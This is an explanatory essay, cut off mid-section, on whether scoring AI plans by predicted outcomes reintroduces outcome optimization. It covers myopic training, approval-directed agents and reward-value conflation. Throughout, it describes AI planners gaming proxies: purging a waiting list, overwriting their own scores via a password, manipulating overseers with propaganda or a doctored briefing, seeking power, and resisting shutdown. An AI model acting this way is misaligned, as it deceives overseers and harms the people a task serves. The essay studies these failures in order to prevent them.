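# Judging AI plans by predicted outcomes, and whether this brings back outcome optimization

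## Grading a plan before or after it is carried out

An AI system that makes plans usually learns from scores which plans are good. The system, called the planner, proposes a plan, and an overseer scores it. The overseer may be a person, a group or another model. The developers then either train the planner towards high-scoring plans or use the plan that scored best. Under outcome grading, the plan is carried out first, and its score depends on the measured results. Under advance evaluation, the overseer scores the plan before it is carried out.

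People who work on AI safety often prefer to grade a plan before it is carried out. A planner scored on measured results can raise its score by improving the results or by tampering with the measurement, and training reinforces whichever works. Getting a high score through behaviour the designer did not want is called reward hacking. If the overseer sets the final score before the plan starts, the planner gains nothing by tampering with the measurement afterwards.

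But an evaluator that ignored consequences would be useless. It has to predict them, and may do so with an outcome predictor, a model that forecasts a plan's consequences or the score those consequences would earn. Developers can train this model on the results of past plans, so outcomes still influence the evaluation indirectly. This raises the question of whether a planner that optimizes against forecasts of outcomes has the same incentives as one that optimizes the outcomes themselves.

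### Two plans for a waiting list

Suppose a health service asks a planner to shorten the wait for a clinic appointment, which is now 40 days. Plan A opens more clinics. Plan B removes patients from the waiting list. Those patients still need a doctor and have to rejoin at the back of the queue, so the real wait gets longer, but the database no longer counts the time they had already waited.

| | Recorded wait (days) | Real wait (days) |
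|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 40 |
| Plan A: open clinics | 30 | 30 |
| Plan B: strike patients off | 15 | 45 |

Plan B is realistic. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) examined the US veterans' health system in Phoenix, Arizona. For a sample of 226 first appointments in primary care, the official data showed an average wait of 24 days, but the inspectors calculated an average of 115. Most of this gap seems to have come from delays in entering appointments, so a record can become this inaccurate without anyone deleting a name. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official electronic list, so their recorded wait had not begun. The recorded waits were used in the leadership's performance appraisals, which counted towards awards and pay rises. In Britain, the National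 Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* covered nine hospital trusts where waiting lists had been improperly altered.

Each plan's score is the number of days it takes off the wait. Outcome grading based on the record gives Plan A 10 points and Plan B 25, so Plan B wins.

Engineers could instead grade each plan by a forecast of the wait. They would take past plans from many health services, note the recorded wait six months after each one, and train a model to predict that figure from the plan's description. If some of those services purged their lists, or if the model can infer how the database computes the wait, it will forecast about 15 days for Plan B. Plan B then wins again, but before anyone has lost a place in the queue. The forecast correctly predicts the recorded wait, which is what the engineers trained the model to do.

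An overseer who asks why each plan would help patients reaches a different conclusion and prefers Plan A, because more clinics mean more appointments per week. Striking people off the list adds no appointments and leaves them as ill as before.

The trained model and the overseer both scored the plans in advance, so timing can't explain why they differed. One reason they differed is that they were forecasting different things. If the same model were trained on real waits, collected by telephoning patients, it would forecast 30 days for Plan A and 45 for Plan B, and Plan A would win by 10 points to minus 5. But telephoning patients costs money, and the database already exists.

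It also matters who does the forecasting, because a trained model's forecast only has to fit the data, while an overseer's has to rest on reasons the overseer finds credible. That requirement rules out Plan B as long as the overseer understands it. An overseer who reads only that the planner will "clean the list" might well approve the plan.

Forecasts of the wait also become less reliable the harder the planner optimizes against them. Suppose a predictor's errors are random and independent, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 days. If the planner offers two equally good plans and the health service takes the one with the shorter forecast wait, that forecast will be about 3 days too short on average. If the planner tries 10,000 equally good plans, the shortest forecast will be about 19 days too short on average. This happens even if nobody is trying to fool the predictor,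 because choosing the shortest forecast favors plans whose waits the predictor underestimates.

### Reward, value and short-sighted training

The clinic example involves a single choice, but most planners act in steps. The usual way to train them is reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. After each step the system receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. Suppose the planner acts once a month and its reward is the number of days by which the recorded wait fell that month. In the first month of Plan A, it signs leases and the wait doesn't change, so the reward is 0. The wait falls by 4 days in the second month and by 6 in the third. The total reward is 10, so training on the total will make the planner more likely to sign leases.

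Waiting for the total is slow, so many systems learn to estimate it. A value function, also called a critic, is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a given state of affairs. A Q-function gives the same kind of estimate for taking a particular action in that state. Leaving aside that many systems count later rewards for a little less, the two fit together like this:

Q(state, action) = reward now + expected value of the next state

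For signing the leases, Q is 0 + 10 = 10. All of it is forecast.

Myopic optimization drops the second term and trains each action only on its own immediate score. The planner then has no incentive to take a step this month for a reward next spring. This prevents reward hacks that need several steps, but it also removes the incentive to sign leases. Myopic optimization doesn't prevent Plan B, which would earn its 25 points in the first month.

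Short-sighted training can produce long plans only if someone builds foresight into the immediate score. The overseer can do this with approval, a score given to an action when the planner proposes it. An overseer who expects the leases to lead to clinics might immediately give the signing 8 points. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that combines short-sighted training with approval. The 8 points of approval closely resemble the Q-value of 10, since both are given now for benefits expected later, and whether that makes a forecast equivalent to a reward is disputed. But the Q-value comes from what the record showed after earlier actions, while the approval comes from what the overseer believes about leases and clinics.

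### Why not just wait and see?

The health service often can't avoid forecasts by carrying out each plan and measuring the real wait, most often because this would take too long. Even in a randomized trial, the result that matters may arrive too late to measure, as *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) points out. Companies that test changes to their websites have the same problem. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) says a typical short-run effect covers around seven days, but the companies want to know about a much longer period. Their standard remedy is a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-run measurements, fitted on historical data.

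The surrogate index relies on the assumption, stated exactly in *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), that once you know the index, the long-term outcome no longer depends on which treatment people received. Plan B violates this assumption. If a service cuts its recorded wait to 15 days by hiring doctors, the real wait is probably about 15 days too, but if it does so by removing people from the list, the real wait is 45 days. A predictor trained on services that hired doctors will therefore be badly wrong about services that removed people from their lists.

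Cost is another obstacle to grading plans after they are carried out. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 experiments on building and running AI models, which took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, or about 65 hours each. A language model can propose another experiment for very little money. So they had a language model forecast how much each proposed change would improve a benchmark score before anyone ran it. They compared its ranking with the measured one, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The model averaged 0.51 across five research settings without records of earlier experiments, and 0.77 with records from the same setting. When it had to pick three experiments out of sixteen, the gain it lost by missing the best candidate was 58% smaller on average with the records.

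That accuracy is useful, but it depends on how well past experience fits the new case. For a change to one model's training algorithm, a simple statistical method that looks up similar past experiments forecast an improvement of 0.018. The change instead worsened results by 0.036, because the model's standard recipe already used that algorithm. The language model, working without any records, forecast that the change would worsen results by 0.035. All these forecasters predict the benchmark score, which is a proxy for real usefulness, roughly as the recorded wait is a proxy for the real one.

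Other work on AI research starts from the same trade-off. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that ideas are now easy to produce but training is slow, and *TasteVal* (2026) notes that a researcher who can predict a result accurately does not need to run the experiment. The TasteVal team also re-ran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds and found that the scores varied, so even a perfect forecaster could not eliminate all prediction error.

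Some plans also can't be undone. If a patient's tumour grows during five weeks off the list, the lost time can't be recovered. *R-WoM* (2025) makes the same case for looking ahead with AI agents that operate computers: many actions are irreversible or hard to undo, so the agent can't learn about them by trying them. It uses a world model to simulate what each candidate action would lead to, so that the agent can take the one with the highest estimated reward. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that work in text, predicting the next web page, the output of a command or a user's reply. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gives the example of an agent trapped in a room. The agent simulates both breaking down a metal door and crawling through an air vent before it chooses the vent.

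### Approval-directed agents

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known form of advance evaluation in AI safety in his December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on the website Arbital. In the essay, an AI agent called Arthur estimates, for every action it could take, the rating its human overseer, Hugh, would give if he considered the action at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead estimate how good each action's results would be and take the action with the best results.

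Hugh need not rate anything in practice, because Arthur uses a prediction of the rating Hugh would give. The definition therefore involves two forecasts. Arthur forecasts Hugh's rating, and Hugh's rating depends on his own forecast of the action's consequences, since Christiano tells him to rate an action higher when he expects better consequences from it.

Arthur's choices depend on how Hugh turns that expectation into a number. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur should drive, because driving has a 99% chance of being the best action. So Hugh should judge the crossing by what Arthur knew at the time, or give a terrible rating to crossing a bad bridge and only a slightly low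 one to needless caution. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

*Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up essay, argues that Hugh needs to know less than one might fear. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh only needs to work out which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think, not where the diamond actually is. Judging a whole future would take far more wisdom than anyone has. The argument assumes that Hugh can get hold of everything the AI knows, which Christiano treats as an open problem.

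He also expects approval-direction to fail gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates plans superficially, Arthur becomes lazy, and somebody soon notices. I expect that depends on what a superficial rating consists of.

 A tired overseer at the health service who glances at the forecast for the recorded wait, and at nothing else, will approve Plan B.

Christiano concedes at the outset that an agent that follows Hugh's ratings will pass over good actions whose benefits Hugh cannot foresee. In chess, Arthur will play the moves Hugh thinks are good instead of the moves that are good. The quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of the two is weaker. Suppose the clinic planner discovers a reshuffle of appointment slots that would bring the real wait down to 20 days, for reasons nobody at the health service can follow. Outcome grading on the real wait would favor it, but the overseer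 picks Plan A, and patients wait 10 days longer than they had to. Farquhar and colleagues accept the same limitation for their own method. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which top players first took for a blunder.

Christiano replies that the imagined Hugh can think for far longer than a real decision would allow, and can call on assistants and powerful computers. Hugh can also rate small internal steps, such as which lines of play to explore, so that the whole system plays better chess than he does. Each generation of agents can help to oversee the next. Christiano also lists the benefit of hindsight among these resources, but it fits poorly with the others, because an overseer who rates Plan B after seeing the new figures is doing something very close to outcome grading.

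The dilemma was still unresolved when Christiano discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that no human can follow. People can refuse, and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them. Or they can approve the design and see whether it works, but if the result then counts towards the AI's score, they are grading by outcomes again.

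## Theory: when a predicted value amounts to a reward for outcomes

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in "Arguments against myopic training" (2020) that having an overseer score plans in advance helps less than it seems to, because approvals good enough to train a capable planner push it towards the same behaviour as a reward for results and are much harder to produce.

The essay is about myopic optimization, which Ngo calls myopic training. Ngo writes the score as M(s, a), the overseer's approval of action a in state s. All the foresight has to come from M.

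That makes M hard to build. The developers of AlphaGo could write a simple program to check who had won a game, and the system learned which moves led to wins. To score every move in advance, they would have needed to understand Go better than the system they were training, which Ngo thinks would have delayed the project by years or decades. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) quotes a similar complaint from the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, that language models usually learn from an expert's judgement of an action, which isn't directly grounded in what happens in the world. Ngo accepts that for plans lasting decades, somebody has to forecast under either method.

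### From approvals to rewards and back

Ngo compares two planners. Developers train the first in the ordinary way, on the total of some outcome reward R. They train the second on single steps, scoring each action by its optimal Q-value under R, which assumes that the planner acts as well as possible afterwards. Both planners do best by choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Working out which future states carry a high reward, and how to reach them, helps both find that action. So a planner can learn to think many steps ahead even though its training scores each step separately.

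A real overseer usually has no R from which to compute Q-values, only opinions about actions. But Ngo points out that any approval function is the optimal Q-function of some reward, and that this formula recovers the reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and "max" is the highest approval available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The formula is the definition of a Q-function, rearranged to put the reward on the left.

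Suppose the overseer gives 10 points to "build". In the next state, the overseer gives 10 to "ship" and 0 to "idle", and then the episode ends. With γ = 1, the implied rewards are:

- build: 10 − 10 = 0
- ship: 10 − 0 = 10
- idle: 0 − 0 = 0

The 10 points for building were entirely a forecast of the 10 points for shipping, so they included a reward for the outcome. A planner learns to build and then ship whether it is trained on the total of the implied rewards or step by step on the approvals.

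Xu sets out the standard result that, when γ is below 1, each reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function, which is the only solution of its Bellman equation. Ngo's R is constructed so that M solves this equation, so M is the optimal Q-function for R. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a related result for language models, where each new token leads to a state that no other route reaches. In that setting, for a fixed policy, reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one, and the proof works backwards from the end of the text. In practice the formula can be hard to apply, because finding the maximum means checking every possible next action. Ngo expects that anyone able to compute good approvals could still find a nearly equivalent reward.

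However, the formula also converts mistaken approvals into rewards. If the overseer gives 12 to building and then 10 to shipping, the implied rewards are 2 and 10. The 2 points for building don't correspond to any result, but come from the overseer's excess optimism.

It also works for an overseer who cares how the planner gets a result. Suppose the overseer gives 10 to shipping a product after running the tests and 4 to shipping it without them, and the product is identical either way. The implied rewards are then 10 and 4 for the same outcome. Alex Turner, who has studied power-seeking in AI, noted in a comment on the essay that rewards for states or outcomes alone cannot reproduce every approval function.

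So approval always amounts to a reward for something, but it amounts to a reward for outcomes only to the extent that the overseer bases it on predicted outcomes. An outcome predictor bases its scores entirely on predicted outcomes, so Ngo's equivalence fits it better than it fits any other evaluator a developer might use.

### Forecasts that carry the manipulation with them

Ngo doubts that advance evaluation protects the overseer from manipulation, and gives the example of a planner that writes novels. The developers want bestsellers, but as a precaution they have it write one paragraph at a time and score each paragraph as it appears. The planner has planned a whole novel full of pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and a good enough prediction includes the propaganda. Reading the prediction sways the overseer a little, so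 the opening gets a slightly higher score. Training then reinforces planning manipulative books before the planner has written more than one paragraph.

Ngo argues that the overseer has to read the propaganda rather than just predict that it is coming. The propaganda may be part of what would make the book sell, and the overseer has to study it closely enough to tell whether it is.

A coarser forecast might blur the manipulative passages but still allow the overseer to judge an ordinary plan, though Ngo thinks this is unlikely. Ngo gives the example of a planner that builds a rocket. To reward it for making a particular bolt, the overseer has to foresee, months ahead, that the rocket will need that bolt. Engineering generally depends on finer details than persuasion does, so Ngo concludes that a forecast too coarse to manipulate anybody is probably also too coarse to train a planner that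 can build rockets.

The rocket example seems weaker, since an engineer can check a bolt against a drawing and a load calculation without picturing the launch. The novel example assumes that whoever makes the forecast also gives the approval. If a model forecasts sales and passes on only the number, nobody reads the propaganda, but the number still includes every copy that the propaganda would sell. An outcome predictor can therefore reward manipulating readers even if nobody manipulates the overseer. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens, and Farquhar and colleagues have since tested agents trained on an overseer's forecasts.

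Ngo also considers a compromise, "semi-myopia", in which the overseer watches a whole run and then scores each action separately. This makes judging much easier, but it brings back the problem with hindsight in Christiano's list of resources. If ten actions together mislead the overseer about the eleventh state, the overseer will look back and approve all ten, which has the same effect as a large reward at the end. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defended myopic training in the comments, agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over a given number of steps should score the actions before that many steps have passed.

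### When the planner can reach its own scores

Ngo's equivalence holds only if the planner cannot influence its training. We can break this condition in the example by adding another opening action, "get the password", which leads to a state where the planner can overwrite its score with 100. The overseer gives getting the password a score of 0. A planner trained on totals learns to get the password anyway, because 0 + 100 is more than the 10 it would get by building and shipping. A planner trained one step at a time chooses to build, because building scores 10 and getting the password scores 0.

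If the one-step planner happened to have the password already, it would learn to overwrite the score, because doing so is rewarded immediately. But its training gives it no reason to seek the password. Formal work on control incentives makes this difference precise. The equivalence fails because the overseer's approvals never included the 100.

Ngo gives this exception little weight. Ngo argues that an agent exploring at random is very unlikely to stumble on a way into its own training code, so an agent that gets in probably intended to. Training would then need to prevent the intention, and Ngo sees little reason to think that one-step training would do so. Ngo calls part of this reasoning very speculative. The reasoning also applies better to agents that start from random moves than to language models, which begin this kind of training with a working knowledge of passwords, log files and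 test scripts.

Nor does every kind of tampering need several steps: Plan B pays off in its first month.

### How much damage a small error does

Shah accepted much of Ngo's case, agreeing that judging actions in advance is a real handicap, that perfect approvals could be converted into perfect rewards, and that short-sighted training need not produce a planner that thinks short-sightedly. Shah's defence was that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe score well, while a small error in approval probably can't. The example was a boat-racing game in which an AI system earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the lap. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

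Some arithmetic partly supports Shah. Xu proves that an error of a given size in the reward at each step can shift the optimal Q-values by up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much. With γ = 0.99, that is a factor of 100, so an error of 0.1 per step can shift a Q-value by 10. If the error raises one action's Q-value by 10 and lowers another's by 10, the planner may choose an action that is up to 20 points worse. If the planner instead uses approvals as the Q-values, and each approval is off by at most 0.1, the chosen action can be at most 0.2 points worse, which is a big difference for one irreversible step.

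The advantage can disappear over many steps. Suppose shipping a product earns a reward of 10, and the planner can instead spend another month polishing it. With γ = 0.99, polishing now and shipping next month is worth 9.9. An overseer who overrates polishing by 0.2 scores it at 10.1 and approves it. If the overseer makes the same mistake every month, the product never ships and the planner loses the full reward of 10, although no single judgement was off by more than 0.2.

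Ngo objected instead that a small flaw in how the overseer forms judgements can produce large errors in many scores at once. Ngo also doubted that approval avoids dangerous side-goals. An agent rewarded for collecting berries has reason to gain power, since power helps it collect more. An overseer who approves of whatever should lead to more berries would approve of gaining power too. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo answered that an overseer who can notice this could equally well penalise it through the reward.

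They eventually traced much of their disagreement to whether people can approve of an action for reasons other than its expected consequences. Shah thought people often do. Most people reject killing one person to give organs to five others, and Shah doubted that they predict the outcomes first. Ngo thought that a planner that invents new strategies will propose actions such habits don't cover, and that the overseer will then have to consider what each action leads to.

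Which of them is right about people hardly matters for outcome predictors. A person may refuse a step because of what it is, whereas a model trained only to forecast results will rate the step poorly only if it tends to go with bad results in the model's data.

### Many judgements or one mistake

Turner's main objection was that the equivalence alone is little evidence that a planner is dangerous. Suppose a random number generator assigns the approvals, and the planner always takes the action with the highest number. This planner doesn't seek power. Yet by Ngo's formula its behaviour is optimal for some reward function, and because most reward functions favour gaining power, the same reasoning would imply that it probably does. Turner concluded that any argument about approval has to start from how the overseer decides what to approve.

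Turner also pointed out that a dangerous plan needs many approvals. If a plan has five harmful steps and an overseer wrongly approves a harmful step one time in ten, the whole plan gets through once in 100,000 attempts, provided the mistakes are independent. Ngo denied that the mistakes are independent, because the overseer judges every step by whether it leads to the same goal. If one false belief causes all five approvals, the plan gets through one time in ten.

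Which figure is closer to the truth depends on the evaluator. If several people with different information each judge one step, the true figure might be close to Turner's. The figure is likely to be closer to Ngo's if one trained predictor scores every step, because the predictor may well repeat its mistakes about the first step on the next four.

### Copying the overseer

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed to a kind of training in which the overseer produces their own answer and the planner's score depends on how closely its answer matches. Nobody evaluates the planner's action. Hubinger had in mind imitative amplification, where the overseer is a person who can consult copies of the model and so improves as the model does. A manipulative paragraph then scores well only if the overseer would have written it.

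Ngo accepted this as an exception in theory and added a note to the essay, but expected other methods to outperform it. The exception still involves forecasting, because the overseer presumably chooses answers based on where they will lead, and a faithful copy reproduces that foresight and any bad aims behind it. But the planner can no longer raise its score by changing how the overseer judges its actions.

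Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, argued that it means little to call training short-sighted because of surface features such as whether it adds up rewards across steps. For example, when a person scores each of the berry-collecting agent's actions, steps towards equipment for deceiving that person earn no approval. When the agent instead trains on its total future approval, the same steps can become very valuable, because a deceived person will approve of much of what it does afterwards. If developers then train a fresh agent to match this agent's value estimates one step at a time, the fresh agent also learns to deceive the person, even though its own training never adds up rewards across steps.

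An outcome predictor fitted to the scores of past plans can pass on deception, much as the forecast of the recorded wait favoured Plan B.

Demski suggested using the term "myopic training" only for methods that satisfy Shah's claim that small errors in the score are unlikely to cause huge errors in the results. Random noise that affects each of the overseer's answers separately would be acceptable, but a wrong conclusion about human values that feeds into many other answers would not be. Demski admitted having no way to turn this into a definition.

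### Recognising a plan one could not have made

Ngo's point about cost assumes that the overseer has to understand more than the planner. Joe Carlsmith questions this assumption in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes one step at a time and tries only to maximise the score for its latest proposal. If the person can recognise a good next step without being able to invent one, the AI scores best by proposing steps that lead to the money.

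The scheme would let a weaker overseer get long-range planning from a short-sighted system. It works only if the overseer can tell good steps from bad ones and the AI cannot seize control of the scoring. If the AI can win approval for plans that won't work, Carlsmith expects it to produce plans that look good but fail, rather than plans aimed at an AI takeover.

That would be a milder failure than the one Ngo fears, but patients on Plan B would still wait 45 days. Carlsmith also accepts that some tasks may be too hard to check and that developers may train long-horizon systems directly because such systems perform better.

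### Adding up forecasts

So far the forecast has taken the place of a Q-value, and the planner has used it to choose an action and then discarded it. Developers can also make the opposite mistake of treating forecasts as rewards and letting training add them up.

Suppose the planner in the first example can keep building indefinitely. Each month of building earns 10 points of approval, while shipping earns 10 points once and ends the episode. A planner trained on total approval will never ship, because it is rewarded for the same expected benefit every month. Ngo's formula avoids this by subtracting the next state's approval, which leaves 0 for each month of building.

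Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this mistake and call it conflation of reward and value. They write r for the true reward of being in a state. V\* is the state's value, meaning the total by which future rewards should exceed the long-run average if the planner acts optimally from there. A proxy reward r̂, the one that developers actually use in training, conflates the two if

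c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only rescale the proxy, which doesn't affect what the planner prefers. What matters is β, the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy is pure value, and close to 0 it is almost entirely true reward. The definition leaves out cases where V\* is itself just a rescaled version of r.

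Their example has three states, called the common state, the means and the end. In the common state the planner gets no points. If it chooses to move, it reaches the means with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. At the means it loses 1 point per step, and a move from there always leads to the end. The end gives the planner M points (here M is a fixed reward, not Ngo's approval function) and sends it back to the common state. The planner can also choose to stay in the common state or at the means.

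With M = 20 and ε = 1/50, a planner that always moves spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points in 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step, which is the highest rate possible. The proxy changes only the reward at the means, giving M/20, or 1 point, for each step there because the means leads to something good.

| What the planner does | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
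|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stays at the means | −1 | 1 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |

A planner trained on the proxy moves to the means and stays there. It never reaches the end, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this example.

The result depends on how often the planner can reach the end. With ε = 1/15, a round takes 17 steps on average and earns 21 proxy points, or about 1.24 per step, so the planner keeps moving. With these payoffs, parking scores higher only if ε is below 1/19.

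The paper's first theorem generalises the example. If the degree of conflation never falls below some fixed positive amount, however small, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the proxy earns the worst possible true reward. In the extended version, Marklund and colleagues prove this for ε below a third of that minimum and M above 9 divided by its square. For a minimum of 0.1, the proof requires M above 900. These limits are cautious. Calculating directly from the definition with M = 20 and ε = 1/50 shows that a β of about 0.073 is already enough to make the planner park.

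### How learned rewards come to contain forecasts

This mistake can also arise when developers learn a reward function from data. A common way to do this is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people tend to choose the clip with more reward, but people also care about what is likely to happen after the clip ends. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, the standard method assumes the viewer is indifferent. A real viewer will probably prefer the clip in which the robot is moving towards the treasure, so the learned reward function rewards being close to it.

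The second theorem of Marklund and colleagues covers an extreme case in which each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state. Any reward earned in that state is the same for both clips, so the viewer's preference depends only on the value of the states where they end. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the standard method learns exactly V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

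Their third theorem applies this learned reward to the three-state example and shows that the planner stays at the means for any ε between 0 and 1, provided M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/50, any M above about 1.02 is enough. Both theorems assume that viewers follow a particular random choice rule and judge each state by its true optimal value, which no real viewer knows. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

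The first and third theorems cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect trouble where the planner can't often return to high-reward states but can easily stay in states that have high value and give little reward. A planner for the health service might be in that position, because it can open a particular clinic only once but can negotiate over leases every month.

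Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and finishing the level ends the game. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a learned reward. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, which suggests that people's anticipation of the key had become a reward for climbing.

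They also describe a hypothetical case in which people want an AI system to shut down and the learned reward gives points for steps toward shutting down. The system could then score more by staying on and repeating those steps than by shutting down.

A related failure occurs in language models trained with a process reward model, which scores each step of their reasoning. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that training on the sum of these scores led a model to write only thinking steps and never solve the problem. The thinking steps scored well, so writing more of them raised the total. The paper proposes replacing the sum with the lowest remaining step score, which extra steps can't raise. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that when scores are summed, a few high-scoring steps can make up for incorrect ones. These step scores aren't necessarily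 predictions of value in the strict sense, so the case parallels the theorems but doesn't test them.

Developers can avoid the double counting by optimising only one step at a time, as MONA does. Van Roy describes another approach, which is to learn reward and value as separate functions from the same human choices.

A third option is to score each action by its advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the planner's current state. The best action then always scores 0 and every other action scores less, so repeating an action can't raise the total score. In the three-state example, each step spent staying at the means would score about −1.37, while moving on would score 0. But this method too depends on accurate forecasts. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Bradley Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

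## Theory: what a planner gains by influencing its evaluator

In the password example, two planners agreed about building and shipping but differed over whether to seek access to their own scores. Causal influence diagrams show why they differed. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which parts of its surroundings a planner has reason to control.

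### Following the arrows

A causal influence diagram has a node for the planner's decision, a node for its score, and nodes for other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. When the health service grades plans by the recorded wait, one chain of arrows runs from the plan to the real wait, then to the recorded wait, then to the score. Another runs from the plan to the database entries, then to the recorded wait and the score, without passing through the real wait. The real wait also affects patients' health, but no arrow runs from their health to the score.

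A planner has a control incentive over a quantity if its decision can change that quantity and the change would affect its score, with the decision's other effects held fixed. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a point for every click. The system might get more clicks if users had arrived with different opinions, but it has no control incentive over those initial opinions because it can't change them. It can have one over the opinions users hold after reading its posts.

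Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over a quantity exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that quantity, to the score. The diagram contains no numbers, so it can't show how strong an incentive is. In the clinic example, the diagram allows incentives over both the real wait and the database, and we need the scores of 10 and 25 to see which is stronger.

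The proposed remedy for the recommender is to score posts by a forecast instead of an outcome. The designers train a separate model of the user's preferences and score each post by its predicted clicks. The user's later opinions then cannot affect the score, so the system gains nothing by changing them. It still has a control incentive over the predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that people would like.

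If the health service does the same, the chains through the database disappear too, because the forecast fixes the score before anyone touches an entry. But Plan B still has the shorter forecast, so the planner will purge the list even though it has no control incentive over the database. The definition of a control incentive excludes side effects like this one, where every optimal plan changes a quantity that has no path to the score.

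Everitt and colleagues therefore also require the model to predict what the original user would click, without the effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions. Designers could train it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own. The health service could similarly forecast the recorded wait assuming nobody edits the list, which gives Plan B a forecast of 40 days and a score of 0. But somebody has to think of list-editing in order to exclude it, and removing an incentive is appealing partly because nobody has to foresee the trick.

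### What one-step training removes

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same criterion to planners that act in many steps. Their Theorem 3.1 compares an ordinary learner, trained on total reward, with a MONA learner, trained one step at a time:

- When the ordinary learner acts, it has a control incentive over every state and every reward from that step to the end.
- The MONA learner has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. In the paper's diagram, the "current" state is the one the action leads to.

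The proof follows the arrows. An action changes the next state, which changes the one after it, and so on to the last reward. The ordinary learner is trained to increase a score that counts all those rewards. The MONA learner's score for each step leaves out later rewards, so no chain of arrows through a later state ends at that score.

This is compatible with Ngo's equivalence between approvals and rewards, because if the approvals are good enough, a planner with no control incentive over next year's clinics can still open them as efficiently as a planner that has one.

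As in the password example, the two learners are rewarded differently for consequences that the overseer's approvals leave out. If signing a lease happens to give the planner access to the waiting-list database months later, the MONA learner gains from that only if the overseer expected the access and liked it. But an outcome predictor could easily reward the lease if past leases of that kind led to short recorded waits, because it can predict short waits without modeling what caused them.

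Farquhar and colleagues say that the theorem does not remove the planner's incentive to make the evaluator expect good results. The planner gains by describing Plan B to a human overseer as "cleaning the list", or by proposing plans that a trained forecaster overrates.

The theorem also describes what training rewards, which is not quite what a planner will do. A step that sets up a later hack may win high approval for some other reason, and the planner can then exploit the position it has reached. Farquhar and colleagues concede that they therefore cannot prove that short-sighted training rules out any class of hacks, but they think stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, raised a more basic doubt in a discussion with Shah about training over short periods. He said that how far ahead a brain-like system plans does not depend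 on how far ahead its rewards reach, and gave the example of a ten-year-old son with a thirty-year career plan.

### Four ratings

How much a planner can gain by influencing its evaluator depends on which version of the evaluator does the rating. Christiano discussed this using Arthur, an approval-directed agent, and Hugh, its overseer. Arthur can take a harmless action or one that hacks Hugh's judgement. The intact Hugh and the hacked Hugh can each rate both actions, which gives four ratings.

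In the clinic example, the harmless action could be opening clinics, and the hack could be sending the overseer a doctored briefing. The briefing is a realistic threat, because on Arbital Christiano suggests that Arthur could advise Hugh in real time on how to oversee better. The ratings might be:

| | Open clinics | Send the doctored briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact overseer | 10 | 0 |
| Misled overseer | 0 | 25 |

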